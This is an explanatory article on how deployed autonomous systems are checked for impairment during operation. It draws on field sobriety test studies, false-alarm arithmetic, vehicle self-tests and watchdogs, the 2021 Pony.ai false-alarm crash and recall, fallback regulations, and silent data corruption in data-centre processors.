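# Roadside and Runtime Impairment Checks for Deployed Autonomous Systems

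## Impairment, and four ways to check for it during operation

A runtime impairment check is a test or observation that looks for a loss of fitness in an autonomous system while it is working. Such systems range from driverless trucks to the language models that companies offer over the internet. All of them passed some kind of test before they went into service, but all of them can get worse afterwards. Dirt can cover a camera lens, a processor can start to return wrong results, an engineer can install a faulty update, or fog can settle on a road that the designers meant the vehicle to drive only in clear weather. The original test result then no longer describes the system. Police have long had the same problem with drivers, because a driving licence stays valid when its holder is drunk. Officers therefore test drivers at the roadside, and researchers have measured how often those tests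 are wrong.

Impairment is a temporary or lasting loss of fitness in a system that met its standard at approval or release. It differs from inability, where the system was never good enough, and from misbehaviour, where a system in full working order does something it should not. A learner who stalls at every junction shows inability, while a sober driver who jumps a red light because he is late is misbehaving. Either may cause the same crash as a drunk driver, who is impaired, but the remedies differ. For machines, inability calls for more development or a stricter approval test, and misbehaviour calls for a change to the system's goals. Impairment calls for repair, a return to an earlier software version, or withdrawal from service until the problem passes.

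Some cases of impairment are borderline. A vehicle that meets fog it was not built for counts as impaired because it was fit for the trip until the fog came and is now unfit, even though nothing in it is broken and it arguably could never drive in fog. A bad software update also counts, because the public still relies on the same service under the same approval.

An approval test, however long or hard, cannot settle whether a system is impaired, because it examines one configuration on one date and impairment comes later. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and lists the ways a machine-learning system departs from its tested behaviour: the incoming data change or deteriorate, services it depends on fail, and relationships the model learned stop holding. Many of these failures do not trigger the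 usual software alarms for crashes and slow responses, because the system stays online and returns technically valid answers while their quality falls. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act physically, makes a similar point about hardware. Nobody may presume that evidence gathered on one configuration still holds after that configuration materially changes, and even a new calibration can alter the risk.

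Regulators have started to write rules on this basis. New UN regulations on automated driving require manufacturers to continuously monitor and report real-world performance after deployment (UN News, 2026). According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, in-service monitoring and safety case than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

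Those regulations concern the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. According to EUR-Lex, the European Union's database of legal texts, an ADS differs from driver assistance in that only an ADS may let the driver disengage from driving. An ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), which ANSI (2018), the US standards institute, quotes as "the specific conditions under which a given driving automation system" works. These conditions include roads, weather and speeds.

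### Four kinds of check

A **self-test** is a check that a system runs on its own hardware or software. For example, when a driver switches on a car, the warning lights for the brakes and airbags come on, the electronics test the circuits, and the lights go out if all is well. A self-test can check parts that nobody outside can see, but if the system is damaged, the damage may also affect the test.

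A **runtime monitor** is a separate component that tracks a system's inputs, internal signals or actions and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback. A carbon monoxide alarm near a boiler works in a similar way. It is not connected to the burner, so a fault in the boiler's controls does not disable it. However, it detects only carbon monoxide in the room, so it misses faults that do not produce the gas.

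A **probe** is a question or task given to a working system because the right response, or the system's usual response, is known. Putting a one-kilogram bag of sugar on a kitchen scale to check its reading is an example. An **external inspection** is an examination by the operator's staff, a third party or an official, rather than by the system itself, such as a car's yearly roadworthiness test at a garage. These kinds overlap, since an inspector may use a probe.

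It is useful to ask what any such check catches and misses, how it can be gamed, and who runs it. The bag of sugar exposes an error at one kilogram but not one at fifty grams. A car owner can borrow good tyres for the inspection, and a machine's software can recognise the test and behave differently during it, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did. A garage that sells repairs gains from finding faults, while a manufacturer usually gains from not finding them.

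### What roadside sobriety tests measure

Police can test a driver for a cause of impairment, by measuring alcohol in the body with a breath test, or for symptoms, with tests such as the walk-and-turn. In the walk-and-turn, the driver walks heel to toe along a line, turns and walks back while an officer counts mistakes, which the police call clues. The standard American battery adds a one-leg stand and an eye test, in which the officer moves a pen sideways and watches for an involuntary jerking of the eyes known as horizontal gaze nystagmus. In the terms above, the battery is a set of probes within an external inspection.

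Its best-known validation is Stuster and Burns (1998), *Validation of the Standardized Field Sobriety Test Battery*. Between May and November 1996, seven officers from San Diego's alcohol-enforcement unit used the three tests on motorists they suspected of drinking. The officers wrote down an estimate of each driver's blood alcohol before taking a breath, blood or urine sample, so the chemical result could not influence the estimate. Of 297 motorists, 214 were at or above the limit of 0.08 percent, and the officers had judged 210 of those correctly, a **detection rate** (the share of impaired cases that a check flags) of 98 percent. The other 83 were under the limit, and the officers had judged 24 of them to be over it, a **false-alarm rate** (the share of healthy cases that a check flags) of 29 percent.

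All 24 "healthy" people had alcohol in them. The lowest reading was 0.02 percent, and nine were between 0.07 and 0.08, so the study gives no figure for sober people judged impaired. It does show that a single symptom test tracks the limit only loosely, since 40 of 76 motorists under the limit would have failed on the walk-and-turn score alone.

The San Diego study's headline result, which police trainers and prosecutors could take into court, was that officers' decisions were right in 91 percent of cases. That figure depends on the drivers in the sample. Nearly three-quarters were over the limit, and those arrested had an average alcohol level of 0.15 percent, almost twice the limit. *Statistical evaluation of standardized field sobriety tests* (2005) reanalysed the data and found that very drunk drivers weighed heavily in the result, that accuracy varied with the alcohol level, and that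 it was "much poorer" than the original report indicated. By a rough calculation, if only one driver in ten were over the limit and both error rates stayed as they were in San Diego, overall accuracy would fall to 74 percent and only 27 percent of the "over the limit" verdicts would be right. The real false-alarm rate at a checkpoint with that mix of drivers would probably be lower, because most of them would have drunk nothing, but it can't be calculated from the San Diego data.

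Another limit is that the study scored the tests against blood alcohol, not driving. Stuster and Burns chose this measure because the law treats alcohol concentration as evidence of impairment. It works because other research has tied alcohol to bad driving, but it leaves some odd cases. One of the 24 false alarms was a psychiatric patient at 0.05 percent whose erratic behaviour had no obvious connection to drink. Officers arrested two others at 0.07 percent because they judged them, perhaps correctly, too impaired to drive.

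The battery also shows how a check can resist gaming. Experienced drinkers can often walk and balance acceptably with a blood alcohol level above 0.10 percent, but according to Stuster and Burns, most cannot hide the eye movement from a skilled officer because they can't control it. Of the three tests, the eye test followed blood alcohol most closely, with a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.45 for the one-leg stand.

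### When nobody can measure the cause

Chemical tests can support field sobriety tests for alcohol, but not for cannabis. *Evaluation of Field Sobriety Tests for Identifying Drivers Under the Influence* (Marcotte, Umlauf and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial in which 121 regular cannabis users smoked a cigarette containing THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis, and 63 smoked a placebo with almost none. About seventy minutes later, officers with the highest level of American training in detecting drugged drivers gave each person the walk-and-turn, the one-leg stand and three other tests, without knowing who had smoked THC. The researchers left out the eye test, which THC is unlikely to affect.

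The officers judged 81.0 percent of the THC group and 49.2 percent of the placebo group (31 of 63 people) to be impaired. The researchers had asked participants to abstain for at least two days and had screened them for alcohol and other drugs, and they found no sign of lingering effects that could explain the placebo group's failures.

Participants also drove in a simulator, so the officers' judgments could be compared with driving performance. Officers had failed 80.9 percent of those who drove badly but cleared only 35.7 percent of those who drove acceptably. The tests carry some information about driving, since people who drove badly also tended to sway and lose their balance, but they are a poor basis for judging any one person. Marcotte and colleagues add that the simulator is a stand-in for real driving and that no gold standard for impaired driving exists.

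A blood test for THC cannot indicate impairment the way a breath test does for alcohol. THC concentration in blood does not correlate with driving performance, and in regular users THC remains detectable for hours or days after its effects wear off.

The 49 percent rate may not hold outside the laboratory. Officers in the trial could not watch the person drive or conduct a roadside interview, and they knew that many participants would receive the drug. Both could have raised the rate. Downey, in *Field Sobriety Tests and the Base Rate Fallacy*, objects that the trial could also have lowered it by excluding people with significant medical or psychiatric conditions, who are the most likely to fail while sober. Other studies found lower rates. Bosker, Theunissen, Conen and colleagues (2012), in *A placebo-controlled study to assess Standardized Field Sobriety Tests performance*, tested 19 heavy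 cannabis users before giving them anything, and 16 percent failed the battery overall, although 58 percent failed the walk-and-turn. In *Identification of ∆9-tetrahydrocannabinol (THC) impairment using functional brain imaging*, a trained officer judged more than 21 percent of people on placebo to be impaired. A few studies that used no trained officers reported rates near zero. The false-alarm rate of a symptom test evidently depends on who takes it, who scores it and what the scorer expects.

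The officers' expectations are more troubling for anyone deciding who should run a check. In 128 cases, officers judged a participant impaired and also recorded a guess about whether the cigarette had contained THC. They guessed that it had in 127 of them. They treated poor balance as proof of the drug, although a third of the people in the trial had not taken it. Marcotte and colleagues suggest confirmation bias, the habit of interpreting evidence to fit an existing belief, as a possible reason.

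### Causes and baselines in a machine

Machines also have measurable causes of impairment. An engineer can measure how much of a lens is covered, how hot a processor runs or how far a sensor has shifted from its mounting angle, and can compare a software file with the released version bit by bit. These measurements can be used like a breath test only if somebody has established how much performance drops at each level of the cause. Without that link, a reading is like a measurement of THC in the blood, accurate but nearly useless for deciding whether the vehicle should be on the road. Checking for known causes will also miss any that nobody thought of.

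Watching for symptoms avoids that gap, because a vehicle that weaves in its lane is a concern whatever the reason. But an unimpaired vehicle may also swerve to avoid a pothole, just as a sober person with a bad knee may fail the one-leg stand.

The same choice has delayed a US plan to put impairment detectors in ordinary cars. Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require them. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) describes two approaches: sensors that measure alcohol through breath or touch, and software that infers the driver's state from cameras and steering data. In February 2026 the agency reported that no product on the market could accurately detect a drunk driver without the driver's cooperation.

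Machines have one advantage over people in impairment checks, which is that a healthy baseline can be available for comparison. A roadside officer has no record of how a stranger walks when sober, but the operator of a truck fleet can have recordings of the same truck on the same road last month, logs from its approval tests, and data from hundreds of identical trucks. Naveed and colleagues therefore start monitoring with the baseline and a statement of expected behaviour and acceptable ranges.

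Baselines go out of date, however. A software update can make last month's recordings irrelevant, and winter changes how a truck normally brakes. Comparing a truck with others in its fleet does not help when they all received the same faulty update at the same time. The baseline also tends to belong to the manufacturer or operator, so a police officer or customer often has to judge the truck without one.

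There is also little evidence on how well monitoring works in practice. Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool for deployed machine learning. Of these, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled evaluations, and nine had evaluated monitoring in live production. So for most of these tools, nobody has published how many bad cases the check finds and how many good ones it wrongly flags, as was done for the police checks in San Diego.

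### Why most alarms can be false

Interpreting an alarm requires knowing how common impairment is, as well as the check's detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 trips and the vehicle is impaired on 10 of them. A check with a detection rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce the following results, on average.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
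| Impaired trips | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Healthy trips | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| All trips | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

The check flags about 109 trips, and fewer than 10 of them are truly impaired, or about 9 percent. In general, if *p* is the share of trips that are impaired, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

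When *p* is small, the share of correct alarms depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Raising detection from 95 to 100 percent leaves that share at about 9 percent, while cutting false alarms from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises it to 49 percent. A second check on the 109 flagged trips, with the same error rates as the first, would raise it to about 90 percent if the two checks erred for unrelated reasons, but often they do not. Low sun that causes a camera monitor to err will do so again five minutes later, and a driver with a bad knee will fail the one-leg stand twice.

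Downey runs the same calculation on the cannabis trial. Two-thirds of the participants had received THC, and 76 percent of those who failed the test were in that group. If only 15 percent of the drivers who take such a test were impaired, 23 percent of those who failed would be impaired.

In ordinary cars, even a low error rate would produce many errors, because Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA warns that 99.9 percent accuracy could still mean "millions to tens of millions" of errors annually. That looks like an understatement, because one error in a thousand trips comes to 227 million. The agency also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. If a detector caught all of them and wrongly flagged one sober trip in a thousand, only about 36 percent of its alarms would be correct.

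### Delay and fallback

An alarm also has to come in time. **Detection delay** is the time between the start of an impairment and the alarm. The delay for a periodic check depends on the interval between checks. If faults begin at random moments, a yearly inspection finds them six months late on average, even if the inspector misses nothing. A self-test at start-up misses faults that begin during the trip. Continuous monitors can be much faster, but waiting for several bad readings before reacting lengthens the delay while reducing false alarms.

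A system's **fallback** is what it does when a check fails, such as stopping safely or handing over to a simpler controller. For road vehicles, the intended result is a minimal risk condition. The British standards body BSI defines this in *Minimal risk condition* (2020) as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot be completed, for instance because the ADS has failed or the vehicle has left its ODD. Draft UN text on GlobalAutoRegs lists several possible outcomes: stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking spot.

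Some of these outcomes are much safer than others. NHTSA considers preventing a car from moving off likely to be effective when the car detects a drunk driver before the journey, but warns that stopping in lane once the car is under way may have serious unintended consequences. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that is balancing or carrying a load, where an immediate stop can itself be a hazard.

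The base rate makes this worse, because healthy vehicles perform most of the fallbacks. In the example of 10,000 trips, about 100 of the 109 emergency stops would be by healthy vehicles. If every stop carries the same crash risk, and a healthy trip carries almost none, the check reduces crashes only when letting an impaired vehicle continue is at least 11.5 times as dangerous as making it stop. Letting a badly impaired truck continue on a motorway may well be that dangerous, but letting a vehicle with a slightly dirty sensor continue may not be. A false alarm has already caused one of Pony.ai's driverless cars to crash.

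## The Pony.ai crash: a self-test that shut down a working car

Pony.ai develops automated driving systems (ADS) in China and the United States. On 28 October 2021, one of its cars was driving itself through Fremont, California, when a software self-test wrongly reported a fault and switched off the ADS. The car then hit a street sign. Every modern vehicle runs self-tests, mostly to check for broken hardware. These tests are much less useful for deciding whether a car should keep driving.

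### How a vehicle's computers test themselves

The most thorough tests run when the vehicle is switched on, before it moves. A memory test writes patterns of ones and zeros into each cell and reads them back. A logic test feeds fixed inputs through the processor's circuits and compares the output with a stored correct result. Both disrupt the processor's normal work, so other checks are needed to detect faults that begin on the road.

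The chip maker Texas Instruments (2023) divides the checks in one of its automotive processors into those that are always on and those that the software runs periodically. A trap for illegal instructions is always on. One periodic check recalculates a checksum, a short number derived from a block of data, over memory whose contents should not change. If the result differs from the stored checksum, something has altered the memory.

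In a lockstep design, two processor cores run the same instructions, and a comparison circuit raises an alarm as soon as their outputs differ. This catches many faults within a few clock cycles, but it doubles the hardware and misses programming errors, because both cores carry out the same wrong instruction. Some chips pass their self-tests but still miscalculate on particular data.

Plausibility checks compare signals that should agree. For example, if the wheel sensors indicate 50 km/h and the satellite receiver indicates 20, at least one is wrong. These checks can find faults that a test of a single part would miss, but someone has to decide how much disagreement is normal. The check that stopped the Pony.ai car appears to have been a plausibility check.

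### One exchange with a watchdog

A watchdog is a timer that restarts a processor unless the processor signals to it regularly. The simplest kind accepts any signal that arrives before the timer runs out, so it can miss some faults. Analog Devices' *Why would a customer require a windowed watchdog part* gives the example of a processor stuck in a loop that happens to send the signal continuously. A windowed watchdog catches that fault because it also rejects signals that arrive too early. Neither kind tests whether the processor can still calculate.

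In a question-and-answer watchdog, a second chip sends the processor a question and accepts only the right answer within a set time. This is a runtime monitor that uses a probe, although for the car as a whole it is part of a self-test. In one power-management chip (Texas Instruments, 2020), the question is a four-bit number, so there are 16 possible questions. The processor computes a 32-bit answer from it through a fixed series of arithmetic operations and returns the answer as four separate bytes. In a related chip (Texas Instruments, 2022), the first three bytes must arrive in the right order during one time window and the fourth during the next.

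Suppose that each window lasts 10 milliseconds and the question is the number 7. A healthy processor sends three correct bytes in the first 10 milliseconds and the last one in the second 10. The watchdog then lowers its failure count by one and moves on to a new question. Several things can go wrong:

- If the program has frozen, no bytes arrive and the watchdog records a time-out after 20 milliseconds.
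- If the program is running late, the third byte misses the first window.
- If the program is running too fast, all four bytes arrive in the first window.
- If a fault has corrupted the program or the arithmetic, at least one byte has the wrong value.

According to Texas Instruments' *Watchdog Sequence Events and Status Updates*, each of these errors raises the failure count by one, and the watchdog repeats the question. Engineers choose the thresholds at which the chip reports a failure and resets the processor. If the reset came at a count of four, a program that froze with the count at zero would stay frozen for about 80 milliseconds.

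The count lets a processor recover from a single wrong answer, but it can also hide a fault. If every second answer is wrong, the count never rises above one, because each right answer cancels the wrong one before it.

The watchdog also has to keep working during the fault it is meant to detect. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* (In Compliance Magazine) recommends a separate chip with its own clock and a reliable power supply. If the watchdog and the processor share a clock and that clock stops, the processor freezes and the watchdog never times out.

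A careless or hurried programmer can weaken the test. There are only 16 questions, so a 64-byte table can hold every answer, and a processor that looks up answers no longer has to do the arithmetic. The programmer can also put the answering routine in a separate task, which may keep running after the driving software has hung. The company that builds the vehicle could take either shortcut, and an outsider would have trouble spotting it.

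Even a well-built watchdog cannot detect when a program that is running normally misidentifies something on the road. The software can mistake a white lorry for bright sky while the processor does every calculation correctly and on time. A watchdog would not have helped in Fremont either, because Pony.ai's processor was correctly carrying out faulty instructions.

### Coverage and time limits

Engineers rate hardware checks by their **diagnostic coverage**, the share of a part's failures that a check detects or controls, with each type of failure weighted by how often it occurs. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for road-vehicle electronics, sets three levels. *Safety Mechanisms in ISO 26262* (2026), a set of engineering notes, gives them as low (60 percent or more), medium (90 percent or more) and high (99 percent or more). Anything below 60 percent counts as no coverage. If a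 memory chip has 100 dangerous failures per billion hours of operation, a check with 60 percent coverage misses 40 of them, a check with 90 percent coverage misses 10, and a check with 99 percent coverage misses 1.

Diagnostic coverage is therefore a kind of detection rate, and false alarms don't affect it. A check that needlessly shut down every car once an hour could still have 99 percent coverage. Diagnostic coverage also applies only to random hardware failures, so it leaves out programming errors.

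A check must also be fast enough for the car to detect a fault and react to it within the **fault-tolerant time interval**. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) quotes the ISO 26262 definition of this interval as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. The blog post *FTTI* (2024) gives an example of 500 milliseconds for a car that accelerates when it should not. If a check runs every 200 milliseconds and the car needs another 150 to cut the power, the worst case is 350 milliseconds, which is within the interval. If the check runs only every 400 milliseconds, the worst case is 550, and the car may already be in danger.

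These figures are less exact than they look. Jones and colleagues point out that engineers can record precisely when a fault begins but must judge subjectively when the hazard begins. They propose scoring the danger from 0 to 100, based on distances, relative speeds, visibility and other conditions, and ending the measured interval when the score passes a chosen threshold. Someone still has to choose the threshold, but everyone can see what it is.

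### Fremont, 28 October 2021

The car had turned right onto Fremont Boulevard and was changing lanes to the left when it struck the centre divider and a traffic sign on it, according to the crash description quoted by The Robot Report, a trade news site. The crash caused moderate damage to the car's front and underside. Nobody was hurt and no other vehicle was involved. The quoted description does not include the ADS shutdown.

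Pony.ai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), filed with NHTSA, explains the crash. During the drive, the software was checking for a geolocation mismatch, a disagreement about where the car was. A "very rare combination" of circumstances produced a small rounding error in the calculation, which the check registered as a real mismatch, and it shut down the ADS. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car's momentum carried it into the sign.

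Rounding errors like this are ordinary. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. In the most common format, 0.1 plus 0.2 comes to 0.30000000000000004, so a test of whether the sum equals 0.3 fails. Programmers normally allow for this by ignoring differences below a set tolerance. The recall report does not give the size of the discrepancy or the tolerance the check used, but it describes the error as operationally immaterial.

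The faulty code was in software version v2_20210712, in later versions up to v2_20210920_RC38, and in v2_20211004. Three ADS units had it at the time of the crash. Pony.ai gives the production dates as 9 July to 28 October 2021, so the error had probably been present for more than three months without causing a crash. The company corrected the code the same evening and updated all the affected vehicles the next day.

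On 19 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Pony.ai's permit to test without a driver, about six months after granting it. The state had never suspended such a permit before. Pony.ai could still test with a safety driver on board.

On 24 February 2022 the federal regulator, NHTSA, told Pony.ai that it believed the ADS had a safety defect and asked for a defect report, which the company filed on 3 March. NHTSA called this the "first recall of an automated driving system", according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal. Pony.ai had fixed all three units four months earlier, so no repairs remained.

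Pony.ai also argued in its filing that it used the system only for its own testing in California and had never put it into interstate commerce. NHTSA rejected this argument in its reply, *Software Error May Cause ADS Shutdown* (2022), partly because the cars ran on public roads, and added that the argument would not change the company's legal obligations anyway. This matters for other companies too, because much early driverless testing involves a few cars that a company owns and never sells.

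Later that March, NHTSA (2022) opened an inquiry into whether Pony.ai had reported the crash on time and accurately. The company had sent its first report on 12 November, 15 days after the crash, and three more by 15 December. Pony.ai said it had made a good-faith effort to comply. The regulators depended heavily on the company for the facts, because only someone with access to its software and logs could tell that a false alarm had caused the car to hit the sign.

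### A response worse than the fault

Pony.ai had good reason to check the car's position, because a car that calculates its position as one lane too far to the right might steer into the divider while trying to change lanes. The programming error was easy to make and to fix. Shutting down the ADS in the middle of a lane change was a more serious mistake, and would have been a bad response even if the alarm had been correct. A car with a wrong position can usually still brake, steer and detect a divider with its sensors, but a car whose ADS has shut down may be able to do none of these. The recall report describes no braking or steering by a backup system after the shutdown.

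In an ordinary car, a driver-assistance function can switch off when it finds a fault, because the driver is supposed to take over. NHTSA's inquiry notice describes the Pony.ai car as operating in driverless mode, so its designers could not count on a driver taking over. In a driverless car, losing the ADS is a fault with its own fault-tolerant time interval, which in Fremont was under 2.5 seconds.

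*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) defines terms for the possible outcomes of a fault. A system is fail-degraded if it keeps working safely but below its normal performance. It is fail-safe if it stops doing its job but reaches a safe state, and fail-unsafe if it cannot maintain a safe state. By these definitions, Pony.ai's shutdown made a working car fail-unsafe.

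A second check before acting would probably have prevented the crash. Rounding errors depend on the exact numbers, which change as the car moves, so the next reading in Fremont might well have been normal. Suppose the software compares positions ten times a second for eight hours a day, or 288,000 times. Even if only one comparison in ten million gave a false alarm, a car that shut down at every false alarm would shut down about every 35 days. Requiring three bad readings in a row would prevent most of these shutdowns if the errors were independent. A lasting error, such as a wrong map, would require a comparison with a different source, such as lane markings seen by a camera.

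Waiting for two more readings delays detection by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly three metres. That delay is a small drawback for a suspected position error, but for unwanted acceleration it would use up two-fifths of a 500-millisecond limit.

A wider tolerance would also have prevented the false alarm, but it can delay a real alarm much longer when a fault develops slowly. If the car's estimated position drifts by 10 centimetres a second, raising the tolerance from 10 to 50 centimetres delays the alarm by four seconds. A tolerance just large enough to cover rounding errors would add almost no delay, and Pony.ai's correction to how the check handled those errors probably added about as little.

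Degraded operation is an alternative to ignoring an alarm or shutting down at once. At the first bad reading, the car could slow down, cancel the lane change and rely more on its cameras while it repeated the check. It would still respond immediately, but if the fault were real, an impaired car would stay in traffic until the second check finished. Degraded operation also works only if the car can drive safely without the suspect part.

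A car that makes a controlled stop can begin on the first alarm, with no added detection delay, but stopping takes time. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but not violent, stops a car from 50 km/h in about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. The recall report does not give the car's speed. If it was travelling at a steady 50 km/h, it covered at most 35 metres between the shutdown and the sign, so prompt braking might have stopped it in time. A half-second delay would have added another seven metres. A controlled stop also requires something to control the brakes, and preferably the steering, after the main system has failed. This is usually a second computer with its own power supply.

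Needless stops also cause problems. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts complaints from San Francisco's transport authority in 2023 about driverless cars that stopped unexpectedly in traffic lanes, apparently for anything from minutes to hours. When a position reading is doubtful, the best of these options is probably to slow down at once, check the reading against another source and stop only if the two still disagree. If a processor is sending wrong steering commands, there is no time for such a check, and a backup has to take over immediately.

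### What the fallback must now do

European rules would not allow a driverless car to respond to a fault by simply shutting down its driving system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires the automated driving system (ADS) to diagnose its own faults and judge whether it can still perform the whole driving task. It must respond safely to minor faults. If a failure prevents it from driving, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means stopping the vehicle in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. The manoeuvre should aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared, although a severe failure justifies harder braking. The vehicle may move off again only after a self-check or an operator has confirmed that the cause is gone.

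That last rule relies on self-checks again. If the self-check that caused the stop is faulty, it may keep a working vehicle stopped in the road until a person intervenes. A self-check that misses the fault may let an impaired vehicle resume driving.

California's April 2026 rules come closer to addressing Pony.ai's problem. According to the California State Assembly, manufacturers must describe how the ADS reaches a minimal risk condition and, for vehicles without a driver, how the vehicle makes a controlled stop if a failure prevents the ADS from reaching one. The state now also requires companies to report cars that become stranded in traffic.

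The UN regulations adopted in June 2026 leave more to the manufacturer. Under draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, the vehicle is expected to end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, but the guidance does not prescribe how it gets there. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a vehicle that relies on a human to take over must bring itself to a safe state if the person does not respond. ISO's industry standard *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) gives minimum requirements and test procedures for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

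Recent research on vehicle design has focused on the seconds between the fault and the stop. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes fail-safe control as a guarantee that the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition within a finite time while obeying its safety constraints. The Pony.ai car hit a sign before it stopped. The review also covers hardware that supports such a guarantee through duplicate parts, different designs for the same job, and physical separation. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) finds that engineers still seldom design a vehicle's sensors, computers, network, power supply and actuators together, based on what the vehicle must be able to do after a fault. A backup computer is of little use, for example, if it shares a power supply with the one that failed.

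*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether a fallback works. ISO 26262 considers how likely a driver is to keep control after a fault. The paper replaces this with transferability, the ability to switch to a fallback within the fault-tolerant time interval without creating new hazards. It writes this as

*T* = 𝒯(*o*, *f*, *s*, *m*, *τ*),

where *o* is the part of the ODD in which the fault occurs, *f* the type of fault, *s* the situation at that moment, *m* the kind of stop and *τ* the time allowed. A success rate counts as evidence only for the conditions in which engineers measured it. A fallback that always works on an empty, straight road may fail halfway through a lane change beside a concrete divider.

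To show with 95 percent confidence that a fallback fails less than once in a hundred attempts, engineers need about 300 independent, failure-free trials for each combination of conditions they want to make a claim about. Under the paper's proposal, they would also record how long detection took, when the fallback began, when the vehicle reached a minimal risk condition and where it stopped.

None of this makes false alarms rarer. The European requirements on failures and minimal risk manoeuvres set no limit on how often a working vehicle may stop itself. A recent exception covers automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), if a car only appears to have left its permitted area, for instance because of a temporary location error, a minimal-risk stop is not justified once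 the car has confirmed that it is still inside, and it may continue immediately.

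## Data-centre chips that compute wrongly without reporting it

Silent data corruption occurs when a processor returns a wrong result, nothing in the machine reports a fault, and the program carries on using that result. A lockstep processor like those in cars would catch many of these errors by doing every calculation twice. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), a paper from Google, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues point out that such duplication takes a lot of energy, time and chip area in ordinary data-centre hardware. Data-centre operators therefore mostly run chips without duplication and try to find the bad ones.

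### Missing files and mercurial cores

Facebook (now Meta) began investigating silent computing errors in 2018. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that calculated the size of each stored file and decompressed it unless the size was zero. On one machine, the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 came out as 0 instead of 156, although 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly gave 142. The program skipped files that were not empty, and they went missing from the database. The machine's logs showed no errors. Engineers traced the fault to processor core 59, which failed only on certain numbers.

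*Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) presents Google's findings on cores that compute wrongly without reporting it, which it calls "mercurial". *Unreliability At Scale* (DSHR's Blog, 2021) quotes the paper at length. Google noticed the problem after a harmless change to a software library made its servers use some rare instructions more often, and a few machines began to give wrong answers. One core encrypted data wrongly but could decrypt its own output, while decrypting that output on any other core produced gibberish. A self-test that encrypted and decrypted a message on the same core would therefore have passed.

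Google reported a few "mercurial" cores, which silently compute wrong results, per several thousand machines. Meta found about one faulty device in a thousand, whereas earlier studies of cosmic-ray errors had assumed one in a million. Mitra and colleagues also estimate about 1,000 silently corrupting chips per million, ranging from 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms. They regard these figures as a lower bound because their tests were not exhaustive. When defects that show up in other ways, such as crashes, are included, about 5,000 chips per million reach data centres with faults that factory tests missed, compared with the 100 to 500 the industry expects.

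### Why factory tests miss these chips

Some chips leave the factory with a defect, and others weaken after months of use. Either way, the error may appear only under particular conditions. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with multiplication. A faulty chip may get 3 × 5 right but give 10 for 3 × 4. Its answer to 3 × 5 may also change with the voltage, with hot spots in the data centre, or from one day to the next. In one experiment, engineers ran the same calculations on a device every day, and it began to fail after six months.

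No test can cover every case. Two 64-bit numbers can form 2¹²⁸ different pairs, and a chip that multiplied a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years to get through them. According to Mitra and colleagues, factories seldom test a chip for more than several minutes. When Google ran long tests on processors it already knew to be faulty, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,200 hours. If errors came at random at that rate, a ten-minute test would have about a 1 in 7,300 chance of detecting one. A test that uses the right instruction at the right temperature is far more likely to detect an error, but the factory does not know which test that is.

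Error-correcting codes, which repair flipped bits in memory, do not help when the arithmetic itself is wrong.

It is also hard to confirm that a suspect chip is bad. Google sends fewer than a tenth of its defective chips back to the manufacturers for analysis, choosing those that look most informative. The manufacturers could not reproduce any fault in 36 percent of the returned chips. Some of those may have been healthy, since engineers may return a whole group of chips when they cannot tell which one is faulty. Another 29 percent failed factory tests that they had once passed, so they had probably degraded in use.

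### Testing in and out of production

Meta's more thorough method, Fleetscanner, takes advantage of the maintenance that every server needs anyway:

1. A server is due for a software upgrade, a reinstallation or a repair, so the operator moves its work to other machines.
2. Fleetscanner runs tests for some minutes, choosing them to suit the type of machine and the time available.
3. It compares the results with known correct answers.
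4. A server that passes returns to work, and one that fails goes to a quarantine pool for investigation.

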